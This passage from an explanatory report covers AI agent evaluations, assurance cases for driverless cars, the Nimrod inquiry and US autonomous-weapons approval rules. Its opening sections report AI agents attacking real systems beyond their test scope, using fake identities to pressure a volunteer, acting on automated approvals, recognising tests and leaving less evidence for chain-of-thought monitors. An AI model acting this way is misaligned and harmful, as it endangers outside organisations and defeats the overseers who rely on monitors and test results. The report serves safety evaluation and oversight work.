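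More realistic tests can help. Four leading models from 2025 did little better than chance when AISI asked them to distinguish its simulated coding sessions from real ones. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI started with 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra produce that turn again. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, and a monitor scored what the agent did.

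Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, while Sol received 73. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about the same.

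The method shares some weaknesses with replaying a recorded drive. Because the conversation is fixed until the last turn, a mistake cannot build up over a whole session. The tasks also come from OpenAI's own staff. A more serious weakness is the test oracle, a monitor that relied on the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor failed to detect misbehaviour.

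In June, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's results are consistent with a better-behaved model, but also with one that is better at recognising tests and leaves less evidence in its reasoning, so they do not show that Astra has learned to avoid detection.

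### Tests that reached real systems

A simulated car crash cannot hurt anyone, but a software agent under test may use the same internet as everyone else. In 2026, several tests caused real intrusions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists three:

- In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by agents that had left one of OpenAI's internal security tests.
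- Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, after somebody mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet.
- In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics and opened files that were not public.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case at Irregular, an outside testing company, in which OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test.

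AISI published the fullest account of such an incident, which happened during its own testing. In July, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

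Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and it left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and reused. OpenAI reports that its model also reused something another company's agent had left behind.

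The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The error cannot explain every case, because agents also exceeded their limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning and when they treated them as part of a fictional exercise.

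AISI's test environment gave the agents open internet access, so they did not break out of it. AISI had judged this access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. It also was not using a purpose-built monitor for the runs. The activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within an hour. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

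### Opposite rankings of the same two models

AISI then built a test based on the incident and gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the agent could reach, so it could not harm anyone. According to Help Net Security, AISI reported in September that Astra completed an attack on software outside the test in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

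The models had ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's tests. In one test, OpenAI gave the agent a nearly impossible task, planted a vulnerable service alongside it, and recorded whether the agent attacked the service to get the answer. The table compares the results.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted service | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
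| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes an attack on simulated software outside the test | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

This may be partly because Astra is more capable, since AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than Sol overall. The tests differ in what might lead the agent to take an unsanctioned action and in how clearly the instructions rule it out, and nobody knows which test best resembles future use. Anyone who claims that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol therefore needs to specify the situations the claim covers.

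Small changes in the wording of instructions had large effects. In an earlier set of AISI tests included in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they stated the limits more explicitly. But users will often give vague instructions, and even 2 in 500 is frequent for an agent that does thousands of tasks a day.

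Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes acted on that reply even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask for approval only works if the agent waits for a person to approve.

Help Net Security reports that AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of these results. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised the targets as simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, according to the system card, other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they acted out of scope. An agent that knows it is being tested may therefore behave better than it would in real use, because it expects to be judged, or worse, because it treats the test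 as a game.

### A harder network in December

AISI's newest result concerns ability rather than restraint. Its most difficult simulated network, Zero Energy, represents a small company with strong security and no planted weaknesses. Agents had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without help or internet access. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

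With 12 successes in 12 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate under the same conditions is above about 78%. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off and no human defenders responded. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A configuration error also let the agents start from a better position than AISI had intended. The test environment is also software that needs verification. More runs would not have revealed this error, because it affected every run in the same way.

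Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The comparison with Sol is the most solid finding, because all three models faced the same network. It also shows how quickly a test can lose its value, since a network can't be used to compare agents if all of them or none of them can enter it.

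### Methods that carry over from physical systems

Testers can expose an agent to real use in stages, much as they move a vehicle from a simulator to a closed course. OpenAI now runs tests that can block a new model before its own staff use it, then restricts internal use for a period. The early stages are the safest for a vehicle but can be among the most dangerous for an agent, because testers switch off safeguards to measure its full ability.

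Testers of software agents can also turn incidents into repeatable tests, as Waymo's researchers did with fatal crashes. AISI did so within two months of its July incident. Its test has the same limitation as scenes from crash reports, because it checks for a failure that has already happened. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

The statistics used in vehicle testing transfer less well to software agents. Calculations of failure-free miles assume that the system stays the same, that test conditions match real use and that one mile does not affect another. New models undermine the first assumption, agents' awareness of being tested undermines the second, and agents' reuse of each other's work undermines the third.

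Developers can also present a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries and define a safety case in terms of deployment. AISI used a wider definition in 2024 that also covers training. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to prefer the wider definition, because an agent that uses tools during training can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

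eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI required isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitors that can trigger a human response. It restarted the run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller runs.

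A safety case for a training run cannot rely on tests of the finished model, because that model does not exist yet, and tests of an early version soon go out of date. In the experimental run that Apollo and OpenAI studied, the model's awareness of being tested rose tenfold before training ended. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop the run in time, with evidence that these would work even if the model behaved badly.

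Engineers can test isolation by conventional means, such as having a separate team try to break out. But OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as able to find previously unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance, so an environment that contained the previous model, or a team of human testers, may not contain the next model. Monitoring is a useful second barrier, although OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to. Engineers need to retest both barriers during a long run, using the most capable version of the model available at the time.

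## Assurance cases, and keeping them valid as systems change

A company that wants to deploy a driverless car may have millions of simulated scenes, a few hundred track tests, a proof about its safety monitor and some months of fleet data. Each supports a different claim, and somebody has to explain how together they justify putting the car on the road. That explanation is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety.

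Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace safety cases to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. A safety case requires the organisation responsible for a risk to work out what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough.

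### The parts of the argument

The argument starts with a top claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on the streets of this city". The context makes the claim precise by stating the operational design domain, the software version and what counts as acceptable. The top claim is too broad to test, so the authors divide it into sub-claims and explain why it follows from them. They keep dividing until evidence can support each sub-claim directly. Many authors draw the argument as a tree of boxes, following the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

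The reasoning that links the claims holds only under certain conditions. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) states these conditions in a separate "side claim", because they are often the main source of doubt. For example, if a developer argues hazard by hazard, the side claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby also split the use of evidence into two steps. The first is a claim about what the testers measured, such as "the car stopped in all 200 track tests", and the second is a claim about what the measurement means, such as "the car stops for people who step out from behind vehicles". Readers who accept the first claim can easily accept the second without noticing that it needs its own justification.

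A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A video of the car hitting a dummy rebuts the claim that it stops. The discovery that all 200 dummies moved at the same speed undercuts the claim, because the tests no longer show that the car is safe, even though it may be.

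### A fragment for the hidden crossing

Suppose a developer claims that its car passes crossings hidden by parked vans at least as safely as a careful human driver. The context is mapped city streets, by day, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. Part of the case might look like this. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows enough to stop for anyone who steps out | 100,000 simulated scenes | No simulated child runs |
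| The simulator gives the same results as a real street | 200 of the scenes, repeated on a track | The track was always dry |
| If the main software fails, the monitor brakes in time | A proof of the switching rule, and 500 track runs with deliberate faults | The monitor cannot react to a person it cannot see |
| Pedestrians behave as the simulation assumes | 3,000 passes by cars in the fleet | Somebody stepped out in only four of them |

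The argument is weakest at the monitor. Neither the main software nor the monitor can detect a child behind the van until she appears. If she appears 12 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h cannot stop in time. The proof of the switching rule is correct, but it does not address this hazard.

The developer could repair the argument by making the monitor limit the car's speed according to what the car can see. With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking, a car can stop within 12 metres from about 35 km/h and within 5 metres from about 20 km/h. The monitor would enforce those speeds as the car approached the edge of the van. The developer would then need evidence for a new and difficult sub-claim, that the monitor can recognise when a stretch of pavement is hidden.

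The fleet data are also weaker than they look, because only four people stepped out in the 3,000 passes. If none of the four was running, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 53% of people who step out are running.

Linking simulation results to behavior on the street requires physical tests, because simulation can miss hardware limits. In Farrell and colleagues' work on a robotic arm for catching space debris, monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced, but experiments on a physical test bed exposed hardware limits that simulation had not shown.

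### What published guidance requires

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers complete autonomous products such as driverless cars. The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 for learned components, and SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) in 2022 for whole systems. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021.

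| Document | What the developer has to argue | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The case deals with a long list of topics or justifies leaving them out, and an independent assessor has checked it | Pass marks, mileages and the choice of tests |
| AMLAS | A learned component meets its safety requirements, in six stages from scope and data to deployment | Whether the wider system is safe |
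| SACE | The whole system is safe, in eight stages that include hazardous scenarios and operation outside the design domain | How safe is safe enough |
| Aurora's framework | The vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy | Whether the evidence is good, since Aurora published the claims and little of the evidence |

For the hidden crossing, AMLAS would lead the developer to check that the detector's training and test images include people half hidden by vehicles. No score on images can show that the car should have slowed down earlier. SACE is more likely to reveal that problem because its analysis starts from situations the whole car will meet. UL 4600 adds in-service measurements called safety performance indicators, such as how often the car brakes hard beside a parked van. Aurora's framework would put the careful approach under "proficient" and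 the monitor under "fail-safe".

None of the four documents sets an acceptable crash rate, so two developers can follow UL 4600 and still deploy cars that differ greatly in safety.

### How much confidence the whole argument deserves

Suppose a top claim depends on 20 sub-claims and the assessors are 99% sure of each. In the worst case the 20 doubts of 1% never overlap, so they add up to 20%. The guaranteed confidence that all the sub-claims are true is therefore only 80%:

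joint confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀), where each d is the doubt about one sub-claim.

If the sub-claims are independent, the figure is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If they are all true or all false together, it is 99%.

A doubt of 20% can matter more than the crash rate the argument claims. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for combining them:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong).

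If a system would have 0.1 serious crashes per million miles when its safety argument is sound and 1 when it is faulty, an 80% probability that the argument is sound gives an expected rate of 0.28, nearly three times the claimed rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to add up doubts in this way, but they no longer recommend it for general use. The resulting confidence falls with every layer of the argument, almost regardless of what the argument is. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several sub-claims.

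| Why there are several sub-claims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They cover different hazards | Average the confidences, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
| They support the same claim with different evidence | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply the confidences | 90%, 89% and 95% give 76% |

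The assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim, which can make the final figure too low. In the second row, the side claim is that the two kinds of evidence are independent. If the assessors are 90% sure of that, the result falls to 89.5%, below the 95% they had from the better evidence alone. A second piece of favourable evidence should not make anyone less confident, even if it only repeats what the first one showed.

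Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods and found examples in which 9 of them gave implausible answers. In one example with 21 hazards, they replaced good evidence about one hazard with bad evidence. The calculated support for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still passed. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the support dropped to 0.08. With another method, an assessor with only 0.1% confidence that the list of hazards was complete would still have 86% confidence that the system was safe.

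Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such results cannot occur in their method. Assessors calculate confidence only after resolving every serious defeater and judging every claim to be true, so bad evidence about one hazard would stop the assessment before that calculation. If they distrusted the hazard list, the result would be close to zero, because everything else is multiplied by their confidence in that side claim.

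This answers the extreme examples but not the milder ones. If assessors are 99% sure about 19 equally important hazards and 80% sure about the twentieth, they may well judge all 20 claims to be true, and the average is still 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the calculation helps to find weak sub-claims, but in this example the weak one is apparent from its own figure of 80%, not from the average.

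Their reply also consists of reasoning and worked examples, but Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments to test whether different assessors would reach similar figures and whether systems with higher confidence figures have fewer accidents. The one experiment in Graydon and Holloway's review used 31 Master's students, whose repeated judgements of the same argument typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-point scale. Until better results exist, the confidence figures are useful for comparing parts of an argument but are a poor basis for a pass mark.

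### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

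*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers". The review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, and would have prevented the loss. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

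In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", with obscure language, a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, audits that checked only the process, and documents that sat on shelves. Producing safety cases had become the kind of thoughtless compliance that the 1970s committee wanted to end. His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

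Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), objects to asking people to argue that a system is safe, since they will tend to look for evidence that it is (*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2016). Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She would instead have analysts look for ways the system could be unsafe, as STPA does. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), Andrew Rae summarised another of her concerns, that a regulator who reads such an argument may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it.

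Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the US regulator do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". Aviation has an excellent safety record, but its designs change slowly and its engineers have learned from decades of accidents. The designers of a new autonomous system have no such history to learn from.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and argue that some objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that developers write the case only when the system is finished. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

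### Looking for reasons the argument is wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter the bias by making the search for defeaters part of the work. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how developers of an assurance case write counter-claims and build counter-cases to support them. At the crossing, a counter-claim might be "the car hits children who run", and the team would look for evidence to support it.

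An assurance case records each defeater and the response to it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that confidence should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters addressed. Severity matters more, because trivial entries can easily inflate the count. Small doubts that nobody can remove stay in the case, but there must be few of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable but 100 might not.

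A team that overlooked a fire risk may also overlook the defeater based on that risk, so someone outside the team should search for defeaters as well. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. To be useful, an outside reviewer also needs access to the evidence, time to study it, and a reward for finding faults rather than for finishing the report.

There is little direct evidence that any of this works. Habli and colleagues note that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth their cost. In one method that Graydon and Holloway review, assessors score both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is. Its developers reported from "preliminary experience" that this reduced confirmation bias, but Graydon and Holloway list no empirical test of the method.

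Psychology offers some indirect support for searching for defeaters. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students research on the death penalty. Students told to be fair still favoured the studies that agreed with them. Those told to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result showed much less bias. Engineers with a deadline and a product to sell may respond differently. A cheap, direct test would be to plant known faults in several safety cases, ask some teams to search for defeaters and others to review the cases as usual, and count the faults each group finds.

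### Which evidence survives an update

Even a sound assurance case describes one version of a system in one environment. When the developer changes the software, engineers do an impact analysis, following the links from the changed part to every claim that depends on it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* explains that this is unreliable for many existing cases because they leave some assumptions unstated, so engineers have to do "detective work" to find out what depends on what.

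Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* which found that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and prone to error. The survey also found that impact analyses are too pessimistic, so engineers repeat work they could have kept. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. If a developer retrains the car's pedestrian detector to recognise cyclists better, the evidence for the hidden crossing might fall into these groups.

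| Evidence | Status after retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distances on the track | Valid | The brakes and tyres are the same |
| Proof of the monitor's switching rule | Valid | The rule and its assumptions have not changed |
| Track runs with deliberate faults | Uncertain | The new detector may fail in ways the old one did not |
| Comparison of the simulator with the track | Uncertain | The new detector may react to flaws in the images that the old one ignored |
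| Simulated approaches to the crossing | Invalid | The old detector produced the results |

Fleet miles with the old version still count for something, but how much depends on the confidence that the update did no harm.

Engineers use regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version, to check that nothing has become worse. The total number of failures can fall even when an update introduces new ones. Suppose the old version failed 40 of 10,000 stored scenes, and the new one fixes 22 of these failures but fails 12 scenes that the old one passed. The total falls to 30, but one of the 12 new failures may involve a child. Engineers should therefore examine each new failure before release. They should also add every incident from the road to the stored scenes, because regression tests cannot find faults in situations that nobody has stored.

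### Monitoring the assumptions in service

An argument can also become invalid even if the software doesn't change. A new school may open beside the crossing, or electric scooters may become popular. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls doubts about such outside conditions "contextual" and suggests monitoring the safety case in operation as one way to manage them.

The developer has to express each assumption as something it can count in fleet data. If the safety case assumes that somebody steps out in one of every 1,000 passes, the developer should expect about 20 such events in 20,000 passes. A count of 45 would be very unlikely if the assumption were correct, so the developer should reopen the claim.

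Monitoring helps only if the developer acts on it in time. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss Barrett and colleagues' example of a claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do this, the developer must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and switch the system off within another day. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step depends on the one before, so confidence in the whole process is about 22%. The figures are rough judgements, but they show that a plan can be likely to fail even when each step is plausible.

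### Rebuilding the argument automatically

Abeywickrama and colleagues have automated part of the upkeep of assurance cases. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety program slows the robot when radiation exceeds one limit and stops it when radiation exceeds a higher one.

Engineers keep a file of required properties, such as the probability that the robot never enters a forbidden zone. Whenever they save the file, a plug-in runs PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities from a model of the robot. The plug-in then rebuilds the assurance argument, with one sub-claim for each property and PRISM's result as the evidence. This prevents copying errors and keeps outdated results out of the document.

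So far the plug-in covers only the design stage. Engineers still manually link the results of a second verification tool and manually add the labels that would later connect claims to live monitors. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave in-service monitoring, later updates and learned components to future work.

A rebuilt argument can also be wrong if its properties don't express what they are meant to. One property is supposed to guarantee that the robot always switches to its cautious mode when radiation is at the warning level, but the formula only requires the robot to be in cautious mode at that radiation level at least once. A robot that ignored nine warnings and obeyed the tenth would satisfy it. The plug-in keeps the record of PRISM's results up to date, but a person still has to check what they mean.

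### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same problem when they approve a product and its maker keeps changing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses predetermined change control plans. Congress authorised these in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI software in December 2024. A maker submits the plan together with the device, and after approval it can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The plan has three parts:

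- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they affect one another

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might allow the maker to release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided that each version still detects at least 92% of strokes in a test set. A change that gives the program a new purpose, such as finding tumours, needs a fresh application.

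The pass marks need to account for repeated attempts. If a version that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the maker tries ten such versions with independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The maker also needs fresh test scans, since a reused set becomes less independent. The plan should also compare each version with the one the FDA originally approved. If each update's detection rate may be half a percentage point lower than the last, ten updates can lower it by five points without breaking the rule.

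Stored scans make a good test because the program's answer does not change the scan. A similar plan for driverless cars would need closed-loop tests and evidence that the simulator was still accurate for the new version of the car's software.

The FDA's guidance allows a plan to include changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one site to another. Whether this suits a system that learns in use depends on when the learning takes effect. If a car collects experience as it drives, but a new version must pass the tests before it controls any car, the plan works much as it does for retraining, because engineers can identify and test each update, even if updates are frequent.

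If a car learns as it drives, each change in its behaviour takes effect before anyone tests it. The developer can still limit what the car may learn, for example by letting it start braking up to 10% earlier or later than normal and testing that whole range before release. This is practical for one or two settings, but not for the millions of weights in a neural network.

When cars learn separately, evidence from one car also stops applying to the others. If 10,000 cars each develop their own behaviour, a good record for the fleet is weak evidence that any one of them is safe, and no single car drives far enough to build a useful record of its own. A regulator therefore could not sensibly approve unrestricted learning on the road in advance, unless a fixed monitor keeps the car safe whatever it has learned. At the hidden crossing, that monitor would have to keep the speed low enough for the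 car to stop for a child who is not yet visible.

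## Who approves autonomous systems today

An assurance case protects people only if someone who can refuse approval reads it. Someone also has to accept the tests as a fair way to judge the system, and someone needs the power to withdraw the system from use later. An aviation authority does all of this for an airliner. Several bodies share the work for an armed drone or a driverless taxi, and the developer does much of it for a software agent.

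### Two reviews for an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

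At the first review, officials examine the design and the test plans, because there is no finished weapon to test. They must verify that people will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also break off an attack, or ask its operator for instructions, if it cannot finish within the intended time and area.

At the second review, reviewers look at test results. The weapon must have been tested in realistic conditions, including an enemy's possible countermeasures, and the tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Both reviews also require a legal review, preliminary for the first and completed for the second.

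The directive sets no maximum failure rate. The standard of testing has to match the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the reviewers decide what standard each weapon must meet. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which rules out avoiding unintended attacks by never firing.

A different official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves plans for operational and live-fire tests in major programmes and in any others on the office's oversight list. Programmes on that list also need the director's approval to depart from the testing rules in Manual 5000.101. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental test strategy for some of the largest programmes and only advises on the others under central oversight.

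DOT&E can therefore reject a poor test plan, but its director has no vote in either senior review, even if the weapon then performs badly. The office evaluates the results and has a seat on the working group that advises the reviewers.

### Exemptions, waivers and modified weapons

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review. (The examples are illustrative.)

| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected | A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft |
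| A supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attack, and targets only equipment | A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship |
| A supervised weapon that defends a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle, and targets only equipment | A gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones |
| A weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A microwave beam that stops an engine |

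An uncrewed combat jet could count as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on its orders. If a pilot orders it to attack a particular formation of enemy aircraft, the pilot has selected the targets and the jet is semi-autonomous. If the pilot orders it to attack any fighter of a certain model in the area, the jet selects the targets, because a type of target does not count as a specific group under the directive. A jet designed to carry out both kinds of order needs the reviews, even if its crews mostly use the first kind.

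The directive doesn't apply to unarmed machines or autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An uncrewed underwater vehicle that only searches for mines would need neither review, and neither would a software agent that breaks into enemy computer networks, although the agent could do serious damage. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department should update its definitions because people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

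In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the reviews but not the duty to test, which applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from the reviews.

A modified weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The list is sensible because any of these changes can invalidate old test results. But the armed service or agency that owns the weapon decides whether to submit it, and the working group advises on that decision only when asked. For smaller changes, engineers must test that critical safety features still work.

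The directive has no procedure for withdrawing an approval. Under it, the weapon's owner must watch for changes that require more testing, and commanders may not use the weapon in ways its approval doesn't cover. Commanders and the secretary of defense can order troops to stop using the weapon, but no independent safety authority can.

### A revision and a new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No revised text is known to be public as of early December, but the department may have issued one without publishing it, so it is unclear whether it met the deadline. The reviews, exemptions and waiver described here come from the 2023 version.

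The same memorandum may give the White House a role in approving test methods for AI, a decision that has mostly belonged to the Pentagon's own test offices. It ordered the secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI in national security. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before publication.

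Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants a separate Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up adoption of uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. The department plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress passes no law.

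The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give a similar command its own budget and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. No other version included the provision, so it may never become law. If it does, one command could both promote autonomous weapons and run their operational tests.

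Hegseth has already shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Under his memo of 28 September, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must accept test results from other services and agencies. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials must issue an interim or conditional approval. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation.

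Reusing test results saves time and loses little if the conditions are the same. But a system that one service tested in a desert may behave differently beside a busy airport, so the benefit depends on how carefully officials interpret "the same use". Many of these weapons could also qualify for the exemption for supervised base defence, leaving the ordinary safety and legal reviews as the main checks before deployment.

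### Fewer people to oversee the tests

DOT&E formally has considerable power over test plans. In May 2025, however, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

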